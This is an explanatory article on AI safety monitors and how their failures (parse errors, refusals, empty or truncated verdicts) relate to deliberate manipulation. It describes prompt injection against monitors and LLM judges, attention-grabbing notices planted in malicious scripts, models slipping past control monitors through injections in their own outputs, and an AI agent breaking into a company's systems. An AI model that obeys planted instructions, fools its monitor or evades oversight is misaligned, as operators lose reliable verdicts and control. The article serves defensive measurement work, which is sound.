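# Treating parse errors, refusals and odd outputs of AI monitors as evidence of manipulation

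## What a monitor should return and the ways it can fail

An AI monitor is a language model that reads content and returns a verdict on whether it is safe or suspicious. The content may be a command that another AI model has proposed, an uploaded file, a chat message, or another model's answer. The monitor usually returns what its operator asked for, either a score or a word such as "allow" or "block". Occasionally its output is badly formatted or empty, or it refuses to read the content. Any result that gives the operator no usable verdict is a monitor failure. Many failures have ordinary causes, but some people write content to cause them, so when a check fails, the operator has to decide how seriously to take that possibility.

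### One call from start to finish

Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, contains a complete small monitor. The operator asks the model whether a user's comment falls into any of twelve unsafe categories. A program inserts the comment into the middle of the operator's instructions, between tags that mark its start and end. The operator asks for the reply in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can read. The fields are a true-or-false "violation", a list of categories and, if there is a violation, an explanation. The reply can be at most 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

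Suppose the comment is "I hate Mondays." The model should write a line of JSON in which "violation" is false. A parser, an ordinary program that extracts the verdict from the model's text, reads that field, and the application prints "No issues detected." A live service would then publish the comment.

The parser is much stricter than a human reader. Anthropic's instructions forbid the model to wrap its JSON in code fences, the marks that set off code in a formatted document. The rule is needed because the parser in the guide would stop with an error at the first fence, even if the verdict inside were sensible.

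Other monitors use other formats. The monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that judge an AI agent's planned steps, asks for written thoughts and then a number from 0 to 100, where 50 means complete uncertainty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's riskier commands in place of a person. Its first stage outputs a single token, yes to block or no to allow, and only a yes triggers a second stage that writes out its reasoning.

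The operator also decides whether to block the content (fail closed) or let it through (fail open) when the parser finds no verdict. Mozilla.ai, in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, documents a parser that looks for the word SAFE or VIOLATION, blocks the content if it finds neither, and records the parse failure separately. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, by Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), monitors scored finished transcripts of agents' work from 1 to 10, and the researchers entered a 5 when they could not extract a valid score, for example because the monitor refused. That may be adequate for comparing monitors over thousands of transcripts, but in a running service it would hide the failure. A 5 entered for a refusal looks the same as a 5 from a model that weighed the evidence and was unsure, and whether the content gets through depends on where the operator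 set the alarm threshold.

A program can also fail open by accident. The documentation for Triton AI, a University of California San Diego service, has an example that blocks a request if a "violation" field equals the number 1 and otherwise prints "Allowed". The developers warn that the application itself must check the format of the reply. If the model put the 1 in quotation marks, it would not match the number, and the program would allow the example's request for a secret key.

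### Why the content can steer the monitor

In the moderation example, the model receives one piece of text. The operator knows which part is instruction and which part is comment, but the model has to infer it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this problem by comparing language models with databases. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can mark a customer's entry as data and the engine will never run it. A language model has no such division and predicts the next token from all the text so far. In the post's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text inside content that a model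 reads as an instruction to itself.

Developers do label the parts and train models to respect the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well that works. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled all of a short conversation about gardening as the user's words, including the passages where the model had reasoned to itself. The classifiers still rated those passages as 85% the model's own reasoning and 2% the user's, which showed that style had outweighed the label. The gardening test used one conversation and one model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to use planted text to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2%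 where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A monitor may treat a sentence in a file as having some of the operator's authority simply because it sounds like the operator. Tags around the file help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such markers and warnings are not a hard security boundary.

An operator can also withhold text from the monitor. Anthropic's auto-mode monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or tool results, so a hostile web page does not reach it directly. However, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent got a job number in a command from a real query or made it up. An operator cannot withhold the file from a file scanner, because the scanner has to read it.

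Content targets a monitor if somebody deliberately wrote it to change or prevent the monitor's verdict. They might use prompt injection, or make the text look forbidden so that a safety filter stops the check. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, found the second method in a real piece of malware.

### What can come back

Take an invented monitor that must return JSON with a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a one-line reason.

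| Result | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Valid verdict | {"score": 1, "reason": "Lists the files in the project folder."} |
| Parse error | "This looks fine to me, perhaps a 1 or a 2." |
| Refusal by the model | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with this file." |
| Cut-off by a safety filter | No text, only a code for "refusal" and the category "cyber" |
| Empty but well-formed answer | {"score": null, "reason": ""} |
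| Truncation | {"score": 8, "reason": "The script opens the password |
| Timeout | Nothing after 30 seconds |
| Valid verdict, score contradicts reason | {"score": 1, "reason": "Sends the customer database to an unknown server."} |
| Valid verdict, remark about instructions | {"score": 2, "reason": "Harmless. The file contains a note asking reviewers to approve it."} |

A parse error means only that the parser could not extract a verdict. A person could easily read the verdict in the table's example.

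Refusals are hard to sort because they reach the operator by different routes. The model may write one itself, or the call may be stopped by a safety filter, a separate system that cuts off a model's input or output when it looks forbidden. A filter's refusal is not a judgement by the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes that it arrives as a successful response, so an operator who counts only errors will miss it. A refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text without the JSON the parser needs, so it is logged as a parse error unless somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a filter can act before the first word or partway through an answer, and advises developers to discard any partial output.

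The order of the fields gives only limited protection against truncation. If the verdict comes last, as in *PreAct-Bench*, a truncated answer keeps the reasoning but loses the score. In the table's example, the score of 8 appears before the cut-off, but a standard parser still extracts nothing because an incomplete JSON object is not valid JSON.

An operator can do much of the sorting by keeping the code that arrives with each response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a normal ending, a reply that hit its length limit, a full context window (the most text a model can handle at once) and a refusal. Requests that fail, for example because a server is overloaded, return an error number and no answer to parse. AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, the equivalent list for Amazon's Bedrock service, also has a code for malformed output. No such code marks an empty but well-formed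 answer. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such answers from language models used to grade code comments, and describes them as a quieter failure than a parse error because the JSON is correct but empty.

Some providers can force a model's answer into a fixed format. This prevents most broken JSON, though OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that refusals and length limits still break the format. It also warns that a model may invent values for required fields when the input is unrelated to them. That is bad for a monitor, because a made-up score replaces a parse error that the operator would have noticed.

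The last two rows of the table can be informative even though they are not monitor failures. In both, the parser extracts a score and no alarm goes off. If the monitor remarks that the file contains instructions, somebody can open the file and check. A score that contradicts its stated reason is more ambiguous. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its auto-mode monitor had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but allowed the command because it mistook an earlier remark by the user for consent. That can happen without any tampering. Some operators therefore add a known-answer check, in which they send the model the content together with a small task whose correct answer is secret. A wrong answer suggests that the model has stopped following its operator, even if the verdict looks normal.

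### Three claims about a failure

A failure, whatever its cause, does not show that the content is clean. The monitor has returned nothing about the content, so the operator knows no more than before the check. Cohen calls a refusal a null result and warns of scanners that treat "no answer" as "nothing found".

Whether a failure is evidence of targeting is a separate question, and the answer is a matter of degree. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the failure is if the content targets the monitor than if it does not. If a monitor fails on 20 in 100 files that target it and on 2 in 100 that do not, the ratio is ten. A monitor that often fails on content nobody has tampered with has a low ratio, so its failures are weak evidence. The base rate, the share of all monitored content that targets the monitor, also matters. If very few people try to target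 the monitor, an accident can remain the more likely explanation even after a suspicious-looking failure.

Someone who targets a monitor does not necessarily intend harm. David C's job applicant is cheating, but only to get an interview. A security team may plant a manipulative file to test its own monitor. An agent's transcript may contain hostile text from a web page that the agent merely opened, in which case whoever wrote the page targeted the monitor and the agent may have had no part in it. Harmful intent is easier to infer with software packages. Cohen advises treating an injection attempt as a warning sign in itself, whatever the scanner concludes. This is persuasive because a code library has almost no legitimate reason to contain a message to a malware scanner. But Cohen's warning sign is the text in the file, so a refusal without such text does not support the same conclusion.

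### Three explanations for a failure

One explanation is a technical accident in the operator's own system or in the model. Servers go down, and Katzy and colleagues saw models write malformed JSON or repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. The operator's prompt can also be the cause. Anthropic's filters sometimes refuse a request because the prompt instructs the model to write out its reasoning, for example in a "reasoning" field. Monitor prompts often call for something similar, as the one in *PreAct-Bench* does. The resulting refusal looks like a reaction to the file, but the file didn't cause it.

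Innocent content can also cause a failure if it is hard to process or sensitive. A log may be too long for the model, or a source file may happen to contain the tags the parser looks for. An article explaining prompt injection may quote an attack that the model then follows. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can set off its filters.

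The remaining explanation is that the author deliberately targeted the monitor. The author may have wanted it to fail, or may have wanted a clean verdict and only managed to break the output format.

None of these explanations for the monitor's failure settles whether the content is dangerous. Ordinary malware can trip a filter just because it is malware, even if its author never thought about AI scanners. An operator who correctly concludes that nobody wrote the file to target the monitor would still be wrong to install the file.

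## How often monitors fail when nobody is attacking

To judge how strongly a failure suggests manipulation, an operator needs to know how often the monitor fails on content that nobody has tampered with. Published failure rates are a poor substitute for measuring this, because they range from zero to more than 80%. One model came close to both extremes when researchers changed only how they prompted it.

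### Eight models grading code comments

Katzy and colleagues published that result at Delft University of Technology in May 2026. The models graded code comments, a task unrelated to safety, but they had to return their verdicts in JSON, as many monitors do.

Five smaller models wrote comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese for code from public repositories. Each judge then received a list of 26 error types, the original comment and the five machine-written versions. It had to return the errors it found and label each version correct, partially correct or incorrect. The eight judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, LongCat Flash Chat, Qwen3 Coder Next, Qwen3 VL 235B, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers translated the whole prompt, including the names of the JSON fields, into the language of the comments.

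The researchers compared four ways of prompting the judge. The plainest prompt contained step-by-step instructions and warnings about known biases, such as a preference for long comments. A chain-of-thought prompt had the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict. A rubric prompt listed explicit conditions for marking each error type present or absent. The hierarchical method divided the error types among seven separate calls. For all four, they set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness by making a model pick its most probable next token. They also capped answers at 10,000 tokens in case a model repeated itself endlessly.

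Most models rarely produced answers the parser could not read, and some combinations had failure rates near zero. But gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts, and LongCat failed unusually often in every language when it had to reason first. The causes included malformed JSON, endless repetition, and refusals, which occurred even though the material was only code comments. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report malformed JSON on around 15% of prompts, a figure that is perhaps lower because it leaves out the other causes.

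Qwen3 VL 235B produced almost no parse errors in most settings. With chain-of-thought prompting, however, more than 60% of its answers in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch were valid JSON with empty fields. Someone counting only parse errors would have missed this and rated the model one of the safest choices for Dutch. The problem disappeared with another prompting method.

Katzy and colleagues found no rule that would have predicted the bad combinations. Failures were slightly more common outside English, but changing the prompt within one language could shift the parse failure rate by 15 percentage points. The researchers also accessed the models through an outside service, and they warn that such services may process requests or add instructions without disclosing it. Some of the failures may therefore come from the service rather than the model. Operators have the same problem, so they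 have reason to measure failures in the whole system as it runs.

Splitting a check into several calls gives it more chances to fail. If a monitor makes seven calls per file and each fails independently 2% of the time, about 13% of files will have at least one failed call. The operator should know whether a quoted rate is per call or per file.

### What makes a format easy to break

Good models commonly give broken answers a few percent of the time when the format is demanding. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, which formally describes the fields that the JSON answer must contain. GPT-5.4 failed the format check in 0.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.1% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 6.1%. These averages give extra weight to complicated schemas with lists inside lists, so a monitor that has to return only a score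 and a reason should fail less often.

The failure rate also depends on the parser. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models as judges of other models' answers. All but the smallest could reliably include a valid JSON object somewhere in their reply, but only a few consistently returned the object and nothing else. A parser that searches the reply for JSON would therefore report far fewer errors than a strict one. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left off a closing bracket or put stray spaces in the field names, so the researchers made their parser more lenient. That repair is sensible, but it changes the failure rate, so an operator who makes it needs to measure the rate again.

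Some formats include a rule that is hard for a model to follow. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper on predicting disagreements between human annotators, the researchers asked a model for weights summing to exactly 1 across eleven classes. Only 86.2% of its answers complied. The failures were often valid JSON with weights that did not sum to 1. A monitor that must return probabilities for a dozen kinds of threat could fail in the same way.

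Raising a monitor's reasoning effort should improve it, but can also make it break the required output format. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes an August 2026 test in which models examined about 80,000 log records and judged whether they were real or synthetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke the format at low or medium reasoning effort, but it did in 10 of 27 attempts at high effort and 15 of 29 at maximum effort. The samples are small, but the increase is too large to attribute to chance. An attack on the model does not explain it either, because the logs were synthetic and the same for every model.

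### Forcing the format

Constrained decoding forces an answer into a fixed format by allowing only tokens that fit it. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

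new probability of an allowed token = old probability ÷ Z

Here Z is the combined probability of all the allowed tokens at that step.

Suppose a monitor begins its answer with a 90% probability on an opening brace, 7% on a code fence and 3% on the "I" of "I'm sorry". Only the brace can start valid JSON, so Z is 0.9 and the brace's probability rises to 100%. When the monitor reaches the score, it might give 54% to a 1, 36% to an 8 and 10% to the word "unclear". The program removes the word, and the probabilities of the two scores rise to 60% and 40%. The parser will now receive a number, but the odds of a 1 relative to an 8 are the same as before, so the correct score has gained no advantage over the wrong one.

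In the example, the model also writes a score in the 3% of runs where it would have started to refuse, which matters for anyone looking for manipulation. OpenAI's service still lets a refusal through, but an operator who runs an open model under a strict format may get an ordinary-looking verdict in place of a visible failure.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of them produced valid output on 11 to 13 tasks (78.6% to 92.9%), and the fifth on all 14. With constraints, all five produced valid output on every task. Some answers also improved in substance, such as when a model that had written a price as text had to write it as a number. But valid output could still be wrong. One model that had to call both a search tool and an email tool still called only the search tool, because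 the schema accepted a single call. Another made both calls and received full marks for an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Larger models also return well-formed answers that are wrong. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, the best exact-match accuracy on text was 83.0%, far below the rate of valid JSON. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research questions, offers a closer parallel to monitoring. One judge model labelled 58.1% of 2,298 answers "non-responsive", while two others applied that label to 17.3% and 10.5%. When the researchers read the affected answers, they found long technical replies. The judge had mislabelled answers in large numbers, and none of those labels was a parse error.

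Output that starts in the correct format can also fail to finish. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* tried enforcing the format and found that the model sometimes printed blank lines until it hit the token limit. The constraint didn't prevent this because JSON allows blank lines between fields.

Researchers disagree about whether constraints also make models less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that they can, because a small model may need room for intermediate work and a rigid schema pushes that work into fields designed for software. Nguyen and colleagues accept that models can reason worse inside JSON, but they attribute this to the prompt and the format rather than to blocking tokens. Their proof holds the prompt, format and reasoning fixed. Constraining the model then divides the probability of each token in the correct answer by the total probability of the allowed tokens,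 which is at most 1, so the correct answer cannot become less likely. In their experiments, constrained models also did as well as unconstrained ones or better when the prompt and format were the same.

The proof holds only if the format permits the correct answer. If a monitor receives only part of a file and must say "allow" or "block", it has no correct answer, and a third option such as "cannot judge" would fix that. Otherwise, both positions support letting the monitor reason in free text and constraining only the verdict at the end.

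### Refusals of innocent material

Refusals vary even more than format errors because they depend on the subject. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found a rate at the low end. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model only to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, and also ran the passages through OpenAI's moderation filter. The rate of refusals or flags was between 1.2% and 3.9%.

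Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked five open models to translate or summarise 100 disturbing passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Qwen3 32B refused none of the requests. GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7.0% of the translations. Llama 3.3 refused 1.9% of translations into German but 13.6% of translations of the same passages into French. GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.3 both refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the output.

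The researchers chose the most severe passages they could find, so these rates would be far too high for a court's whole workload. They are more relevant to a monitor that reads such material. Some models that rarely refused added warnings instead. Gemma 4 did so in 26.5% of its translations, and a similar warning before a JSON verdict would make a strict parser fail.

Security work produces the highest refusal rates. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The refusals include vague, unhelpful answers, and the students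 often asked for instructions, whereas a monitor is asked for a verdict. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the same models would refuse as monitors.

Students who mentioned that they had permission, for example by saying they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who did not. People may be more likely to claim permission when a request is risky, but the claim itself seems to cause some of the refusals. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests without it, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Monitor prompts often open with a similar statement about the monitor's role, so it is worth testing them with and without it.

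Campbell and colleagues recorded no refusals for log analysis, but safety filters can still block it. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the company attributes the blocks to filters that could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines instead.

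Refusals and filter blocks can be more common with more capable models. Cisco Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of its main log test because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, even though the testers' account belonged to a programme that relaxes those safeguards for security professionals. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because filters blocked the harmful-looking answers that the models were supposed to judge. Monitors have to read such material, so they may refuse often in normal use. Anyone looking for refusals that were provoked deliberately has to distinguish them from these routine ones.

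### Measuring the rate for one monitor

The operator starts by collecting trusted content, whose origin is known well enough to rule out tampering. Good candidates are the company's own source code, staff documents, and transcripts of agents that had no access to the web or to strangers' files. Live traffic is more plentiful, but some of it may attack the monitor, and the resulting failures would be counted as ordinary ones.

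Trusted content, by contrast, tends to be too easy. Testing a monitor on a company's tidy English code will not show how it handles a Greek invoice or a malware report. The operator should add difficult material, including very long logs, articles about prompt injection, security reports, and files in every language the service accepts. If the service is likely to encounter malware, the operator should also add malware samples, after somebody has checked them for text addressed to an AI scanner.

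The test should use the same prompt, parser, provider and settings as the live monitor. For each run, the operator should save the raw answer and the code returned with it, so that a program can count a filter's refusals separately from broken JSON. The operator should also count first attempts separately, because a retry often succeeds and hides the failure. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent every request three times and attributed 27% of the variation in outcomes to chance. The operator should also read a sample of the valid verdicts, because empty fields and the mistaken labels in *RefusalBench* would not trigger an alarm.

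Then comes the sorting. Here is an invented baseline for one model version.

| Trusted content | Runs | Parse errors | Refusals | Empty answers | Timeouts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English source code | 6,000 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Greek source code | 500 | 41 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| English malware reports | 500 | 2 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| All | 7,000 | 47 | 74 | 9 | 1 | 1.9% |

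The overall failure rate of 1.9% doesn't match the rate in any of the three groups. Parse errors are routine on Greek code but happened only 4 times in 6,000 runs on English code. Refusing a malware report is very weak evidence of manipulation, but the operator has never seen the monitor refuse Greek code. A real baseline should also separate short files from long ones, because long inputs can cause truncation and timeouts. Rates like these give the probability of a failure when there is no attack, which is only one half of the likelihood ratio.

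The operator has to repeat the measurement after every change to the model, prompt, parser or settings, and also on a schedule, because providers change their systems without notice. Dai and colleagues ran their Wikipedia test every two weeks. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion. OpenAI announced neither change. An operator with only a July baseline might have mistaken the sudden refusals for an attack. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* also advises security teams to audit their refusal rates and warns that unseen model updates can alter behaviour.

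### No failures in 3,000 runs

A good monitor may not fail at all when tested on a particular kind of content. This gives an upper bound on its failure rate for that content, but the rate may still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a single run succeeding is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The operator looks for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

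(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. With 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on p is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. As a check, 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is 0.0497, or about 5%.

If a monitor completes about 3,000 test runs without a failure, the operator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A monitor that fails once in a thousand runs would pass such a test only about one time in twenty. The true rate may be much lower than 0.1%, but even a small rate may matter at scale. At 0.1%, a service that checks a million files a day would have about a thousand failures daily without any attack.

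Small tests reveal very little about failure rates. Biskupski and Kleber used 15 texts to test whether models kept to a format, and 15 clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%. The shortcut gives 20% because it is slightly too cautious for small samples. In the invented table, the 500 Greek files without a refusal put the refusal rate for Greek code below about 0.6%. The 6,000 English files don't lower that limit, because the rule covers only the kind of content tested.

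The runs must also be independent. Sending 100 files 30 times each produces 3,000 results, but if the monitor tends to fail on particular files, the test has had only 100 chances to find one. Repeats help measure randomness, but lowering the ceiling on the failure rate requires more files. If one failure occurs in 3,000 runs, the rule of three no longer applies, and the ceiling is about 4.7 ÷ n, or 0.16%.

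## What a model returns when the content does target it

The likelihood ratio depends on both the ordinary failure rate and how often the monitor fails on content that targets it. Researchers have measured the second far less. Those who attack language models in experiments usually count how often the attack changed the answer, but seldom how often it produced a refusal or unreadable text. Their results still show that successful manipulation often leaves no visible failure, because a model can follow a planted instruction and return every field in the right format.

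### False facts and broken formats

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), a Purdue University study, tested attempts to break the format of a model's answer or change its content. Five models turned six kinds of industrial document into structured records, for example datasheets into product records and shipping manifests into customs classifications. The researchers planted instructions with five aims, and these succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

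The success rates below are theirs. The last column follows from how JSON parsers work.

| Aim of the planted instruction | Success rate, lowest to highest task | Would success cause a parse error? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify a fact | 74–97% | No, if the false value is of the right type |
| Leak information | 61–71% | Usually not |
| Break the required structure | 61–71% | Yes, if the parser checks the structure |
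| Suppress information | 27–78% | Only if a required field goes missing |
| Override the original instructions | 36–58% | Depends on the new instruction |

Falsification succeeded most often in every task, and it is the hardest to detect because a false price fits the price field as well as the true one. The equivalent for a monitor is a suspicion score of 1 on a file that deserves a 9. Watson and colleagues suspect that falsification works because it looks like an ordinary correction, which models are supposed to accept. Even a successful attempt to break the output's structure may cause no parse error, since a parser that reads only the score will ignore an extra field.

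Results varied much more between models than between tasks. The three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, followed between 83.8% and 89.7% of the planted instructions, while GPT-4o followed 55.8% and Claude 10.7%. Claude almost never broke the structure (1%), but it followed 45% of the falsification instructions. If each aim had the same number of trials, falsification made up about 85% of the successful attacks on Claude and about 36% of those on GPT-4o, so the successful attacks on Claude left the fewest visible signs.

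Claude sometimes reported the attack. In one procurement task, it wrote in a field for compliance flags that the document contained an instruction to change the quoted price, and that it had ignored the instruction and used the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential section looked out of place, but leaked the confidential reference number by repeating it in the warning. A monitor can make such a report only if its output format has a field for remarks, and the report is useful only if somebody reads that field.

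The experiment is a limited guide to how monitors behave. The documents were synthetic, and the models were extracting and rewriting information, not judging whether something was safe. In half of the trials, the planted instruction came at the end of the prompt, which a monitor's operator normally controls. When it was inside the document, the success rate was 57.0%, which is the more relevant figure for a file scanner. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the output contained marker text, so an answer that merely quoted the marker could also count. They ran 150 trials without an attack but did not check whether those outputs were correct, so there is no ordinary failure rate to compare with.

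The paper is also inconsistent in two places. It lists "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" among its models, but its results refer to "Claude Sonnet 5", so it is unclear which model did so well. It also gives the number of trials as 3,000, but the design it describes, with five documents per task and three wordings per aim, would produce 4,500. The contrast between aims is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the overall 65.1% is a poor guide to how a current monitor would perform, because three of the five models were small and GPT-4o is old.

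### Wrong verdicts in the right format

Models that grade other models' answers do a job closer to monitoring. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a weakness they found in these graders by accident. They were training a model by having a judge compare each of its answers with a reference solution and return YES or NO. The model drifted into writing only a stock opening phrase, and the judge kept returning YES.

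The researchers then tried ten near-empty answers, some just a single character, on five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B passed them 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Each pass was a correctly formatted verdict. In a separate test on ordinary answers, the parser could read 99.8% to 100% of each judge's verdicts, so an operator who watched only for parse errors would have had no reason to worry. Nobody had set out to deceive the judge in the original training run, so a wrong pass, like a parse error, doesn't prove targeting.

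Most deliberate attacks on judges aim to change the verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45. Its summary of the threats covers eight papers in which the judge is the target, and the measures it lists for them are raised scores, reversed choices and missed unsafe content. None of these measures counts refusals or unreadable answers, which is a large part of why nobody can give a general figure for how often attacks cause these failures.

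An automated search for effective attack text against Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had a success rate of 73.8%, one of the higher rates in the survey. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes the same result and divides attacks on judges into those that give the judge a command and those that shift its verdict by altering the content itself. An investigator who opens the file may find a planted command, but an attack of the second kind leaves no such message.

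Commands can work even when the judge has to write a detailed justification. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, asked twelve models to review 898 research papers and return a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a score in JSON. They then hid an instruction in each paper where human readers could not see it. Among papers it had originally scored below 8 out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 76.0% and gave 70.9% an 8 or more. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 9.5% and 1.8%.

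Added text can change a safety verdict even if it contains no command. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a short framing text before or after each of 300 harmful replies. The replies themselves stayed the same, so a judge that graded only the content would have returned the same verdicts. One framing made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, changed a smaller share of its verdicts under that framing, but changed 12.3% under another. None of the framings had much effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Two people checked a sample of changed verdicts, including some on harmless refusals, and confirmed 90 out of 100 as errors by the judge.

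The grading prompt mattered as much as the model. The same framing changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts under a longer prompt, but only 1.7% under a shorter one that told it to ignore tone and framing. The longer prompt had also warned the model about such replies, so a warning alone was not enough.

Newer models resist plain commands well, at least in some tasks. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight systems, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models. When the task was to decide whether to block a user's message, direct injections and self-justifying statements overturned at most 6% of any system's blocks. A reframing that changed what the message appeared to ask for overturned 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks, though the researchers note that letting such a message through is not necessarily a mistake.

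One of the eight systems, TypeSafe AI's Jev, writes no text. It returns probabilities for answers to questions that the developer has set in advance, so it cannot write a refusal or malformed JSON, and manipulation can only appear as a different number. Adding forged information to the input did not get any of the user messages that Jev had blocked past it, but the same kinds of forgery made it miss 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged. The older Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged once the researchers added a single statement. The same statement made another safety classifier, Prompt Guard 2, flag more injections. A monitor's resistance in one task is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in another, even when the attack is the same.

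Reading the model's reasoning does not always help either. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, AI judges became more lenient after reading that their verdicts would have consequences. The researchers obtained a usable verdict from all 18,240 judgements, partly because they used another model to interpret answers that simpler rules could not parse. They also did a keyword search of the written reasoning of one judge, DeepSeek-R1, and found no references to the consequences in 4,560 judgements. The search could have missed an unusual paraphrase, as could a reviewer skimming the same reasoning.

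The manipulation may also come from the AI being monitored. *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols* (Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues) reports that frontier models in red-team tests could consistently evade a range of monitors by putting prompt injections in their own outputs.

### Signs that manipulation can leave

Some manipulation attempts are recognizable. In March 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which runs customers' code on its network, found scripts containing notices to AI reviewers that vouched for the code. One script had thousands of lines of these notices in several languages. Its researchers then added similar notices to 100 scripts they knew were malicious or abusive, and made 18,400 calls to seven models to classify them.

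Very heavy repetition raised the detection rate for five of the seven models. The largest increase was from 65% to 91%. The attempt backfired on those models, and the operator received an ordinary verdict of "malicious". But the detection rate fell for the other two, in one case from 90% to 72%. Smaller amounts of text sometimes worked better for the attacker.

Cloudflare also reports that the models detected about 99% of scripts in which the notices made up most of the text. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because such scripts would tend to be short, and the models caught nearly all short scripts even when they contained no notices. The comparison within each model is better evidence because it uses the same scripts with and without the notices.

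At the heaviest repetition in Cloudflare's test, at least two of the frontier models stopped following the required format and returned garbled text or refusals, which an operator would see. Content written to obtain a clean verdict can therefore cause a monitor failure instead. Cloudflare gives no rate for these failures. It also describes no comparison with harmless text repeated just as heavily, so the volume of text may have caused them, whatever the notices said. An operator who saw only the garbled answer could not tell these explanations apart without opening the script.

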